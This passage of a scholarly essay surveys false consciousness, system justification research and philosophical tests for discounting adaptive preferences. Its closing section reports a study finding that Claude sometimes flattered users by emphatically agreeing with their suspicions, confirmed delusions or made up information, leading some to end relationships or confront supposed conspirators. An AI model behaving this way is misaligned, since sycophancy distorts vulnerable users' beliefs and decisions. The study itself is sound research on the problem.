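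The valley's politics have also changed. When Gaventa first worked there, many homes had pictures of Franklin Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy on the wall, but in 2016 about 80 per cent of voters in its four counties chose Donald Trump. Those votes aren't enough to establish false consciousness. Gaventa argued in a 2019 article that commentators who concentrate on such votes overlook the region's local activism, past and present. A person can vote for a president whose policies may hurt her and also campaign against a mine above her house, so we can't tell from her vote alone what she thinks is keeping her poor.

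### Just, or merely unavoidable

James C. Scott argued that Gaventa had overlooked hidden resistance. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, he distinguished a thick version of false consciousness from a thin one. In the thick version, subordinate people believe in the values that justify their position, so a labourer thinks it right that the landlord takes half the crop. In the thin version, they believe only that the order is natural and unavoidable, so the labourer may hate giving up half the crop but see it much as he sees drought.

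Scott rejected the thick version because of the hidden transcripts described in the last section. He also thought scholars had taken tactical statements too literally. Russian peasants who refused to obey officials often claimed to be following the true wishes of the tsar, which the officials had supposedly concealed. They may have believed this, but it was also the safest thing to say if the revolt failed.

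Scott did allow that, under two conditions, people might come to believe in the values that subordinate them. One is that they expect to hold power over others later, like the young wives in Kandiyoti's account who will one day be mothers-in-law. The other is that their rulers watch them constantly and keep them from talking to each other. Elkins claimed something close to this second condition about plantations, though Scott's evidence from the slave quarters suggests otherwise.

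Scott considered the thin version much more plausible but still wrong. People who have never heard of another kind of society can still imagine one in which the masters serve them, or one with no masters at all. Many have rebelled because of such ideas. In a passage that Gaventa quotes, Scott asked why subordinate groups so often act "as if their situations were not inevitable" when history suggests that they usually are. Most slave and peasant revolts failed, so the rebels had often overestimated their chances. If that is right, false beliefs have sometimes caused rebellion, while people with a more accurate view did not rebel.

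But people can imagine a different order without thinking they could bring it about. Aggy, the enslaved cook, looked forward to a day of vengeance, but she expected God to carry it out. Scott's evidence also comes disproportionately from people who rebelled, sang or told stories, and those who had given up would have left less evidence. Many people have probably thought their situation both unjust and unavoidable.

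People who obey because they think they can't change their situation suffer from false consciousness only if they are wrong. An enslaved woman in Mississippi in 1840 who thought that she and her neighbours could not end slavery was probably right. The thin version of false consciousness therefore describes a distorted belief only where people could have succeeded but thought they couldn't, and historians can seldom establish that.

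### Seeing one's interests and staying at home

The philosopher Joseph Heath argued against the assumption that people will act together if they understand their interests and could advance them that way. They often face a collective action problem, in which each person does better by leaving the work to others, even though all would gain if everyone took part.

Suppose a landlord overcharges a thousand families. Joining a campaign against him costs a family 50 in lost wages and risk of eviction. If the campaign succeeds, rents fall and every family gains 200, whether or not it joined. Each family that joins raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, so if all thousand join, success is certain and each ends up 150 better off. But joining raises a family's expected benefit from lower rent by only 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, and costs it 50. Even if the other 999 have joined, it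 can expect 199.8 by staying out and only 150 by joining. So nobody campaigns, although every family knows the landlord is overcharging it.

This is a harder problem than foot-binding, which families had reason to give up once enough others had. In the rent example, a family is always better off leaving the campaign to others, so a pledge would need an enforcer, such as a union that can penalise members who break a strike.

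Suppose a priest convinces all thousand families that the rent is fair. They behave as they did before, and they still don't campaign if a reformer later convinces them that it is unfair. So if people's motives are like those in the example, false beliefs are not needed to explain their obedience, and correcting those beliefs would not end it. Heath thought that critics should look for problems of this kind before concluding that people are irrational. A reformer who did so would spend less time telling the families they have been deceived and more time building a strike fund.

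Heath's argument explains why people don't act, but it doesn't explain why some of them say, in private and at no risk, that the rent is fair. Nor does it explain why some working-class people vote against taxing the rich to help the poor, when voting the other way in a secret ballot would take no extra effort or risk. If everyone reasoned as the people in the example do, there would also be fewer strikes and uprisings than there are, so some people must care about more than their own expected gains. Anger at injustice is an obvious possible motive, and someone who thinks the rent is fair won't feel it. Beliefs about fairness could then affect whether people overcome a collective action problem, even though they don't create it.

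### Why beliefs would come to serve rulers

Jon Elster and the philosopher Michael Rosen focused on the added claim that people hold distorted beliefs because those beliefs protect the social order. This is a functional explanation, which explains a thing by its effects. Biologists, for example, say that polar bears have white fur because it helps them hunt. Natural selection provides the cause, since paler bears caught more seals and left more cubs. Elster asked what plays the role of natural selection in a society.

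The belief that poor people deserve their poverty benefits the rich by reducing demands for higher taxes. For that benefit to explain the belief, as a functional explanation claims, it has to cause more people to adopt the belief or keep holding it. It might do so if lower taxes leave rich people with money to buy newspapers, they appoint editors whose opinions they find sensible, and readers pick up those opinions. Everyone involved could be sincere. Researchers could check each step, for example by seeing whether a newspaper's readers change their minds after it changes owner. Elster complained that Marxists usually pointed to the benefit and left out the steps that lead from it back to the belief.

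G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx, replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know how it works. Naturalists before Darwin had reason to think that animals have certain features because those features are useful. Similarly, if ideas that favour a ruling class regularly spread when the class needs them and fade when it doesn't, that would be evidence that the need explains the ideas. Elster answered that some third factor could cause both the need and the ideas. In *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), Rosen examined the mechanisms Marxists had suggested and found none convincing.

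Elster also thought Lukes's third dimension of power was ambiguous. Lukes might have meant that rulers deliberately shape what their subjects want, or only that the subjects' wants happen to suit the rulers. Elster doubted that rulers are often able to shape wants deliberately. He thought people usually resign themselves without help, through processes like sour grapes, and that rulers benefit from this resignation without having caused it. If so, it seems wrong to call the resignation an exercise of power.

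The drunken holidays on plantations may be an exception, if Douglass was right about the slaveholders' motive. But the secret Sunday school on Freeland's farm suggests that such efforts could fail without the masters noticing.

### A motive to find the system fair

In a 1994 article on stereotyping and "the production of false consciousness", the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed a mechanism that could work without any scheming by rulers. They suggested that people have a motive to see the existing social order as fair, even when it harms them or their group. This idea became system justification theory. Its supporters link the motive to several ordinary needs. Believing that people mostly get what they deserve makes the world seem less frightening and more predictable, and makes it easier to get on with others who believe the same.

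Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023) reject the theory, but in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)* they describe how this motive is supposed to interact with the wishes to think well of oneself and of one's group. A company director can satisfy all three motives by believing that the company pays people fairly. For a secretary at the same company the motives conflict, because if the pay is fair, she and the other secretaries presumably deserve to be at the bottom. According to the theory, she will sometimes defend the pay scale anyway.

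This partly meets Elster's demand, since it identifies a cause in the secretary's own mind. But on this account she holds the belief because it comforts her, and the directors' benefit is a by-product. If she were equally comforted by thinking that the company was rotten and would soon collapse, the directors would lose that benefit, and the theory describes no mechanism that would restore it. System justification would therefore explain why she is content without showing that her belief exists because it serves the directors.

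#### The boldest prediction

In 2003, Jost and three colleagues used the theory to predict that the people who suffer most from a system may, under some conditions, defend it more than those who benefit from it. Psychologists call this the status-legitimacy hypothesis. The reasoning came from cognitive dissonance. A person at the bottom has two uncomfortable thoughts that a person at the top doesn't have, that the system puts her at a disadvantage and that she helps keep it going by putting up with it. If people acted only from self-interest, we would expect the opposite pattern, so good evidence for the hypothesis would strongly support the existence of a separate motive.

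The 2003 article reported, for example, that in American surveys people on low incomes were more likely than people on high incomes to say that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard.

In 2013, Mark Brandt tested the hypothesis on much larger surveys. He measured how legitimate people found the system by their trust in government and confidence in institutions. FORRT's replication database entry, *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, records his study as a failed replication of the 2003 article. The average effect, in the United States over many years and in countries around the world, was usually close to zero or in the direction opposite to the one predicted.

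Defenders could still say that the effect appears only in the right conditions. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues, 2020) looked for those conditions in 66 samples totalling 12,788 people from 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder, with the top rung for people with the most money, the best education and the most respected jobs. They also answered four sets of questions about the system, including whether society is generally fair and how much they trusted the government.

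People higher on the ladder found the system more legitimate. The difference between the top and bottom rungs was about 15 per cent of the scale, and the estimated difference was in the same direction in every country. The psychologists then tested conditions under which at least one theory predicts that people at the bottom will find the system fairer than people at the top do.

| Condition that should reverse the gap | What happened to the gap |
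| --- | --- |
| People identify weakly with their own class | It narrowed, and vanished among those who identified least |
| They have low self-esteem | No reliable change |
| They feel that they contribute to inequality | No reliable change |
| Their country protects civil liberties well | It widened |
| Their country's culture stresses merit and hard work | No reliable change |
| Their country's incomes are very unequal | No reliable change |
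| They think the hierarchy will last | It widened |

The gap never reversed. The result for civil liberties is especially hard for the theory to explain, because people who are free to protest should feel more dissonance about not protesting. That result fits the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, in which reminding students of their freedom made no difference to their attitudes.

The result about lasting hierarchies bears on Scott's thin version and on sour grapes. If people came to accept whatever they thought they couldn't change, low-status people who expected the hierarchy to last should have found the system more legitimate than those who expected it to change, but they found it less legitimate. Brandt and colleagues suggest that people may see the permanence of inequality as one more reason to object to it. The finding needs confirming, though, because answers to the two questions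 that measured stability weren't closely correlated.

Most of the participants were students, with an average age of 25, and none lived in Africa. Only a third put themselves in the lower half of the ladder, so the study included few very poor people. It had enough participants to detect modest effects of personal characteristics, but only large effects of differences between countries. Brandt's earlier study partly makes up for these weaknesses, because it used more representative surveys and reached the same conclusion.

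#### Where the prediction partly holds

A survey of 6,162 New Zealanders found the predicted pattern only in judgments about ethnic relations. Asian and Pacific Islander respondents, whose groups have lower status than Europeans, rated those relations as fairer than Europeans did. The researchers had expected this only when people judged the particular hierarchy that disadvantaged them, and these groups did not support the political system as a whole more than Europeans did. Māori supported it least.

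The result shows that a lower-status group can find a hierarchy fairer than the group above it does, but it doesn't show why. Many Asian and Pacific Islander New Zealanders, or their parents, chose to move there, and they may be comparing it with somewhere else. Māori didn't choose to live under a government that colonists set up on their land. Different points of comparison could explain why the three groups diverge, whereas a motive to justify the system ought to affect all of them.

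Other researchers have suggested that the effect depends on being objectively poor rather than on feeling low in status. Valdes (2025) tested this in China and the United States in *Across borders and time*, a doctoral thesis that includes four studies. In both countries, people who felt higher in status justified the system more. Objective measures of status gave the theory only weak and inconsistent support, and only in China. A second study, from 2024, used data from 42 nations and mostly supported the view that people defend a system when it serves them or their group.

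### Pride, hope and accuracy as rival explanations

Rubin and colleagues accept that some disadvantaged people defend the systems that disadvantage them, but they think no special motive is needed to explain it. Their explanation builds on social identity theory, which holds that people want to belong to groups they can think well of. They list eight ways this wish, along with a wish to see society accurately, can lead someone to speak well of an unequal system. For example, members of a low-ranking group may enjoy looking down on a group that ranks lower still, as Ambedkar said of poor Hindus. They may hope the system will let their group rise, or they may extend their pride in their country to its institutions.

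According to system justification theory, people who identify strongly with a disadvantaged group should generally defend the system less, because they care more about a group it harms. Rubin and colleagues, who propose a rival theory, mostly expect them to defend it more. They cite a reanalysis of data on 590 African Americans with experience of a criminal case, in which those from more close-knit neighbourhoods thought the justice system more legitimate. They also cite Brandt and colleagues' finding that people with low status who identified with their class found the system more legitimate. In the original article, however, which three of these critics co-wrote, the effect was indistinguishable from zero for people at the very bottom.

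Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence that system justification amongst the disadvantaged is positively related*, tested the idea about national pride. Among about 10,900 people in a European survey who were poor or belonged to a group that faced discrimination, those who felt closer to their country were more satisfied with its institutions and trusted them more. This could mean only that people feel closer to a country that has treated them well, so the psychologists also ran two experiments with 290 Italian women in all. In the first, women who wrote down three things that marked them out as Italian then judged Italy's political system more favourably than women who wrote down things that made them unique as individuals. In the second, the same happened among committed feminists.

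The experiments were small, but they suggest that questionnaires about the system partly measure patriotism. A woman who has just thought fondly of Italy may say its politics work well without approving of how it treats women. That would make such answers poor evidence of false consciousness.

Jost has replied that it is "at best, incomplete and, at worst, completely misleading" to explain such attitudes by rational self-interest. He and other supporters also argue that the wish to see society accurately can't explain why people think it legitimate. This second reply seems right. A secretary who notices that directors earn more than she does is being accurate, but she hasn't concluded that they should. Rubin and colleagues answer that she may be accurately reporting a general agreement that the difference is fair. But we would then need to know why the secretaries joined in that agreement.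 Five of Rubin and colleagues' eight explanations apply only where people already see the hierarchy as stable and legitimate, so they can't explain how people first came to see it as legitimate.

The most recent evidence is mixed. Valdes followed New Zealanders through the 2023 general election, which changed the government. People generally found the system fairer if their side had won and less fair if it had lost, as a theory based on group interests would predict. But some disadvantaged people on the losing side continued to defend the system. This would be explained by hope about the future under Rubin and colleagues' approach, and by a feeling that the system was under threat under system justification theory. Perceived threat explained their answers better.

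Valdes also tested whether defending the system makes people happier, as the theory claims. In an analysis of four survey rounds, people who justified the system more were later more satisfied with their lives and, through that satisfaction, came to see themselves as higher in status. The effect disappeared in a stricter analysis that separated changes within each person from lasting differences between people. Contented people may therefore just tend to approve of the system, without that approval making them content.

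### How many of the disadvantaged think the system is fair

Disadvantaged people may accept the system even though the status-legitimacy hypothesis fails. If 60 per cent of rich people and 40 per cent of poor people call a society fair, the hypothesis is wrong about that society, but its defenders can still ask why 40 per cent of the poor call that society fair.

The data from the 30 countries allow a rough estimate of how many people at the bottom see society as fair. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores mean seeing society as fair, the average participant scored −0.64. If this scale behaved like the average of the four measures, someone on the bottom rung would score about −1.1 and someone on the top rung about −0.2. If scores followed the usual bell-shaped spread around those averages, about one person in six at the bottom and two in five at the top would rate society as fair.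 By this estimate, some people at the bottom of these mostly young and educated samples accepted the social order, but most did not. Acceptance may be more common among older or poorer people, or in places the study didn't cover.

These figures are compatible with the claim that some disadvantaged people justify a system that harms them. They give much less support to the claim that the system survives because of such beliefs, since most people near the bottom seem to put up with a society they think is unfair. Heath's explanation would fit this majority better, as would fear or a lack of realistic alternatives.

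The figures also don't show that those who approve are mistaken. Brandt and colleagues found that low-status people were more likely to think the system legitimate if they thought it was easy to get ahead. That could be a reasonable judgement in a country where many poor children become prosperous. Researchers could test for a false belief by comparing what people think their chances are with how often people like them rise. They could then test whether that belief discourages collective action by telling a random half of them the true figure, as the economists in Riyadh told men what their neighbours really thought, and seeing whether more of that half join a union or sign a petition.

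## When a contented person's preferences should be discounted

Telling someone her true chances of getting ahead can correct a false belief but not a want, since wants aren't true or false. Suppose a woman says she is content with very little, and interviewers have ruled out that she says so out of fear, out of politeness or as part of a shrewd bargain, so she does want only what she has. Other people still have to decide how much weight her preference deserves, for example when they ask whether a law has harmed her or whether her consent makes their treatment of her acceptable.

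Showing that a contented person has adapted to her circumstances can't settle whether her preferences should be discounted. Nearly everyone stops wanting some of the things they can't have, and people who never do are often miserable. Philosophers have therefore looked for a further feature that separates suspect adaptations from sensible ones. Their proposals are easiest to compare when applied to three people.

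One is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see, and moves to a new city for his career without giving much weight to the friends she leaves. She is happy, partly because she believes she serves him well. In *Servility and self-respect* (1973), Hill found her puzzling because something seems morally wrong with such deference, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain.

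The next is a monk who gave up a good income at thirty, took a vow of poverty, and no longer wants the house and car he used to own. The last is a woman who lost the use of her legs at twenty. For a year or two she badly wanted to walk again, but she now likes her life and says she would turn down a cure. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has defended people like her against the charge that their contentment is merely adaptive.

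### When adapting is reasonable

A preference is always for one thing over another, but people who call a preference adaptive often forget to say what the other thing is. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose, so she studies philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law isn't adaptive, because she always had it. She has an adaptive preference only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, and would do so even if she could become a great composer. By this standard, most of the women in earlier sections who bargained with patriarchy had not adapted, because they preferred a bad option only to a worse one.

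Enoch thinks real adaptation is usually slightly irrational, even when it is a good idea. If a millionaire offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. The teenager is in a similar position if she puts philosophy above music for peace of mind, since she has learned nothing that makes philosophy the better career. But a preference she formed for peace of mind can still be her own. It may also get her through a bad situation, so Enoch doesn't think this irrationality is a reason to blame her or to ignore what she wants.

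The disabled woman may not be irrational even in this sense. After years of using a wheelchair, she knows what it is like, which she could only guess at when she was twenty. People can also become content without changing their preferences. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on patients with permanent colostomy bags, who are happier than they expected to be, and happier than patients with temporary bags, but would still rather live without one.

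### Injustice in the history of a preference

Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but thought the state should not forcibly end it, because the wives had entered it voluntarily. Enoch objects that Mill treated the women's consent as decisive without asking how they had come to give it.

Enoch's first premise is that consent matters because it lets people shape their own lives. If a woman's consent made no difference to whether others could permissibly have sex with her, she would have little control over a central part of her life.

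The second premise is that shaping one's life takes more than having the final say over it. Enoch calls having the final say sovereignty, and distinguishes it from nonalienation, which is living by one's own values and commitments. A person can gain one while losing some of the other. If a friend stops a weak-willed man from breaking his diet, the man's life fits his commitments better, but he has lost some sovereignty.

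The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that a preference is not fully someone's own if injustice towards her shaped it. Enoch defends this premise partly by ruling out alternatives. He describes a woman in a strongly patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband can have more food than he needs, and who wholeheartedly approves of doing so. If inner harmony made a preference autonomous, she would be more autonomous than a neighbour who does the same thing resentfully. Enoch thinks this is the wrong way round, since her approval may just show how deep the oppression goes.

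The fault can't lie simply in what she wants, either. Another woman might go hungry out of love in a place where nobody expects it of her, and Enoch sees no failure of autonomy there. And if someone used unjust means to give a person better preferences, those preferences wouldn't be her own, even though their content would be fine. So the fault must lie in how the preference was formed. All preferences have outside causes, and Enoch proposes that injustice distinguishes the harmful causes from the rest. Aesop's fox stops wanting the grapes because the vine is too high, which involves no injustice. The fox's change of mind would not be autonomous if it had owned the grapes and Aesop had stolen them.

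So when a woman consents because of a preference she formed under injustice, her consent may not have its full moral force. The usual objection to interfering is that it would stop her from living by her own commitments. In this case that objection is weaker, and it may not apply at all.

Enoch adds that the injustice normally has to be one the person herself suffered, and that it has to affect the preference in the right way. Someone who is kidnapped and locked in a room with a piano for years, for example, might come to love playing. That love is still the captive's own, because the wrongness of the kidnapping played no part in forming it. Preferences can also be more or less autonomous, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it influenced them. A person can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway, though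 Enoch admits he hasn't worked out exactly what this requires.

Hill's description of the Deferential Wife lacks the detail needed to apply this test. If her school and family taught her that girls exist to serve, and this wronged her, her deference is not fully hers. If she grew up as her brothers' equal and began serving her husband later, it may be fully hers. The monk passes, but a man might not if his starving parents left him at a monastery when he was six, after a landlord took their land.

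The disabled woman's case shows that one person's contentment can have several causes. She likes her work and her friends, and if her injury was an accident, injustice played no part in her liking them. But she may also have stopped wanting to travel because no bus in her city takes a wheelchair. If the city owes her a bus she can use, her contentment with not travelling fails the test.

Oddly, the theory counts a man's wish for a deferential wife as more autonomous than her wish to defer to him. If he grew up expecting women to wait on him, his preference also came from an unjust upbringing, but the injustice was to his sisters. This doesn't refute Enoch, because a preference can be entirely a person's own and still be bad. But the people whose choices lose protection will mostly be those who have already been wronged.

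### Approving of one's own preference

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences that others have dismissed as sour grapes are rational, and that an adapted preference is worth pursuing if the person who has it endorses it on reflection. For example, someone who loves the food she grew up with has no reason to distrust her taste just because she grew up with it.

The monk and the disabled woman both pass Bruckner's test easily. The monk has probably reflected on poverty more than most people have. A man who sneers at a promotion he once wanted fails the test if he would be embarrassed to realise why he sneers at it.

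The Deferential Wife is harder to judge. She believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, so when she reflects on her deference, she will approve of it. But the belief and the deference probably came from the same upbringing, so her approval gives the deference little independent support.

Bruckner accepts that the reflection must meet some standard, because someone might reflect and still endorse preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. He also thinks that requiring full information about the alternatives would be too demanding, since hardly anyone has it. A reasonable compromise might be to ask what the wife would think after spending some months among couples who make decisions together. This test would still depend on an outsider's theory of what has distorted her judgement, because choosing that experience over a few months in a convent requires one.

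### Preferences that work against basic flourishing

*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), by Serene Khader, is about the problem development workers face when deprived people say they want something that seems bad for them. Khader counts a preference as suspect if it works against the person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that made flourishing difficult, and the person would probably give it up under better ones. She doesn't define the problem as a lack of autonomy, because she thinks doing so encourages outsiders to ignore what poor people say. She assumes that people generally want to flourish, so a preference for going hungry needs explaining.

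The woman who starves herself for her husband's sake is a clear case. The Deferential Wife is less clear, because she has enough to eat and a safe home. Her preference works against basic flourishing only if flourishing includes having some aims of her own, which is more controversial than including food, health and safety. The monk's choice of poverty isn't suspect, even if fasting damages his health, because he made it when he was well off.

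Khader's test could give the wrong result for the disabled woman. An assessor who lists the ability to walk as part of basic flourishing will decide that her contentment is suspect. Barnes objects to this reasoning because it assumes that disability makes a life worse, then uses that assumption to dismiss disabled people who say it doesn't. Their testimony is some of the best evidence available. An assessor could avoid the mistake by listing what walking is for, such as getting around and seeing friends, which the woman can do if buildings have ramps.

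The condition about better circumstances raises a further difficulty. If the monk inherited a fortune and lived in a villa for a year, he might come to like it, but that would hardly prove he had been wrong to want poverty. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that because some experiences transform what people want, the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from the standpoint of one time in her life and unobjectionable from another. So discounting a person's preference requires a reason to trust her later judgement more than her present one, as well as a prediction that she would change her mind. There is good reason to trust the later judgement of someone who has gone from hunger to regular meals, because she has experienced both. But the monk knew both comfort and poverty before he took his vow, so the year in the villa would not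 give his later judgement the same advantage.

*Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to how well someone's life is going from preferences that are a poor guide to what justice requires. Only the first kind involves irrationality. The disabled woman might be right that her life is good even if she is wrong to think the city owes her nothing, so a transport planner can believe everything she says about her life and still fix the buses.

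### Whether adaptation matters at all

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the preferences in the usual examples are troubling, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are troubling.

Two invented cases make this plausible. Ann wanted to be an architect, lost interest after her country barred women from the profession, and now lives exactly as the Deferential Wife does. Beth lives the same way but never wanted anything else, and would have deferred to a husband in any society. If Ann's life is troubling because she has no say in it, then so is Beth's, although Beth has not adapted. The disabled woman has adapted, and her life may not be troubling at all. So the problem seems to be having no say, whether or not the person has adapted.

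Enoch and Khader could accept much of this. Enoch doesn't object to the fox's adaptation as long as nobody wronged the fox, and Khader objects only to adaptations that do harm. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) defends the concept more directly, arguing that some adaptive preferences are faulty because the person made a mistake in reasoning. That would explain what is wrong with the fox's preference, but a woman who has never imagined another life may not have reasoned badly.

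Adaptation still affects what a preference is evidence for, and Dorsey's argument doesn't seem to show otherwise. If the government defended its ban by pointing out that women like Ann no longer want to be architects, Elster's complaint about utilitarian planners would apply, because the ban caused their indifference. Beth's indifference would be slightly better evidence that the ban is harmless, since she would have felt the same without it.

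### The charge of paternalism

All these tests except Bruckner's allow an outsider to conclude that a person's considered wishes deserve less weight. The outsider is often richer, better educated and more powerful than that person. Husbands, masters and colonial officials have claimed to know what was good for the people under them.

In *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*, Dular and Ward criticise the inference that because some members of a group have internalized their oppression, members in general lack some capacity, such as autonomy or an understanding of their own situation. They find this inference in work on women's autonomy and in Jason Stanley's book on propaganda. Stanley argued that subordinate groups lack alternative accounts of themselves and so come to accept an ideology of their own inferiority. Dular and Ward reply that such groups do have their own accounts,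 which outsiders seldom hear. Scott's evidence of hidden transcripts supports this reply.

Dular and Ward argue that the inference does several kinds of harm. People learn to trust their own judgement partly from how others respond to it, so repeated doubts about an oppressed group's competence can make it harder for its members to make decisions. The inference also gives powerful people a reason to treat themselves as the experts on other people's oppression, and it draws public attention away from violence and discrimination towards the victims' supposed confusion. Outsiders may come to treat members of the group like children, who have rights but need someone to manage them. Outsiders may also mistake resistance for submission, as when enslaved people broke tools on purpose and relied on white people to blame clumsiness.

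Finally, they compare the inference to a protection racket, because dominant groups create and spread the ideas that oppressed people supposedly absorb, and then claim to be best able to help.

Dular and Ward are right that the inference is invalid. If one wife in fifty resembles the wife Hill imagined, it doesn't follow that wives in general can't judge their own interests. Dular and Ward don't deny that internalized oppression exists or object to studying it. But they count Hill among those who use the inference, which seems unfair if he meant only to describe one imaginary woman and ask what was wrong with her attitude.

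They also claim that dominant groups are much more likely than oppressed groups to accept oppressive norms. The surveys described earlier give this mixed support. People of low status were more critical of society than people of high status, but in most countries women justified wife-beating more often than men did.

Their account of the harms is plausible but has little evidence behind it. They acknowledge that oppressed people usually keep their self-trust, and that doubts about their competence mainly make life harder for them. Their most detailed example is a transgender person who wrote online about being afraid to mention doubts to a doctor, in case it affected their treatment. This shows how harmful it can be to have someone else judge your competence, but not that philosophers' arguments about internalized oppression are to blame.

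Any harm these arguments do wouldn't make their conclusions false. Enoch writes that great damage would be a reason not to announce a true conclusion, but no reason to disbelieve it. He also denies that his theory insults anyone. When he says that injustice shaped a woman's preference, he blames the people who treated her unjustly and leaves open whether she is responsible for what she does. This answers the charge of insult fairly well, but officials could still use a theory like his carelessly.

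Dular and Ward advise that when oppressed people seem to act against their own interests, observers should at first assume those people have a good reason. This is sound advice, given how often such reasons appeared in earlier sections. An observer can follow it and still change her mind about a particular person after learning more.

### Doubting a preference and overriding it

Doubting a preference is much less drastic than overriding it. In Enoch's account, showing that injustice shaped a woman's choice removes one objection to interfering, but it isn't a reason to interfere. The reason would have to be something else, such as a serious danger to her health.

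Other objections to intervening remain. The woman's sovereignty is still at stake, because she has said what she wants and someone else would be deciding for her. Interventions are expensive and often fail. And if she has chosen the best of several bad options, taking it away leaves her worse off. A woman who becomes a man's third wife because her community despises single women has consented to marriage over being single, but not to having only those two options. Her marriage therefore doesn't excuse the community, but banning it would leave her single, which she liked less.

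A government that doubts a contented person's preferences can do much without overriding anyone. It can remove the injustice, open a school, or make it easier to leave a marriage, and then see what people choose. It can also decline to help. Enoch points out that we often have reason to help a friend with a plan we think unwise, because it is his plan, and that this reason is weaker if the plan comes from the way others have wronged him. For example, a neighbour who would never stop the Deferential Wife from moving away from her friends might still not offer to help her pack.

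### What an observer would need to know

The tests require very different knowledge about someone like the Deferential Wife.

| Test | What the observer has to find out |
| --- | --- |
| Enoch's | How she came to defer, whether that history wronged her, and whether she has since made the preference her own |
| Bruckner's | Whether she would approve of her deference on reflection, and whether her upbringing has already settled the answer |
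| Khader's | Whether deferring damages her basic flourishing, and what she would want in conditions she may never have experienced |
| Dorsey's challenge | Which harm or wrong is present, whether or not she has adapted |

Harm to basic flourishing is easiest to establish when it is physical. A doctor can tell that a woman is malnourished without knowing anything about her childhood. Applying Enoch's test requires knowing a person's history and taking a view about justice, and he accepts that people will disagree about whether, say, a Mormon upbringing wrongs girls. He also warns that it can be very hard to tell a woman whose preferences have adapted from one who has chosen the best of bad options, and that finding out might require morally unacceptable prying.

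Mistakes would be common even with a fairly good method. Suppose that 20 out of 100 deferential wives would stop deferring if they had a fair chance to live differently, and that an interviewer classifies 80% of each group correctly. She will pick out 16 of the 20, but also 16 of the other 80, so half of those she picks out will be misclassified. If the government then offers all 32 a training course, the 16 misclassified women can decline it, but if it dissolves their marriages, it will end 16 that the women would have chosen anyway.

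## What AI systems have been shown to do to users' beliefs and judgments

Some people defer to AI chatbots much as Hill's Deferential Wife defers to her husband. They ask what to write to a friend, whether they were right in a quarrel, and whether to leave a partner. They may be getting good advice, or they may be losing track of what they themselves believe and value. Researchers have looked for signs of this loss in experiments and records of real conversations.

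### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about the world are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. This differs from losing influence over one's life or institutions. A rich and powerful woman would be situationally disempowered if a chatbot falsely convinced her that her colleagues were spying on her.

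The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a user's values were, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". The potential to distort beliefs was rated severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. For value judgments, it was rated severe if the user systematically left moral questions to Claude. For actions, it was rated severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of her life.

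The researchers found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 0.01 per cent. They also found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 per cent of conversations and actions in 0.018 per cent, but no signs that value judgments had been. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it because it didn't sound like them.

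The researchers looked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so their findings don't show that most of the severe cases led to it. The low rates are also sensitive to rating errors. In a check against human raters, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one severity level of the human's, but a model that rated moderate cases as severe could still meet that standard. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent.

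The rates varied much more by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. Software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use, had a rate below 1 per cent. The overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mainly asks Claude about her marriage.

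Claude seldom introduced the false beliefs. Most often, it emphatically agreed with something the user already suspected, which researchers call sycophancy. Users typically asked Claude to judge people in their lives and accepted its verdicts with little argument. Distortion was more common among users who treated Claude as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it to get through the day, or were in a crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. These users may have been more easily influenced, but they may also have arrived with more distorted beliefs.

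### Whether the problem is growing

Sharma and colleagues studied trends in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual distortion became more common in the summer, then less common towards the end of the year.

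Users had begun to talk more about the riskier subjects, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and we would expect a new model's effect to appear almost at once. People may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude as they got used to it.

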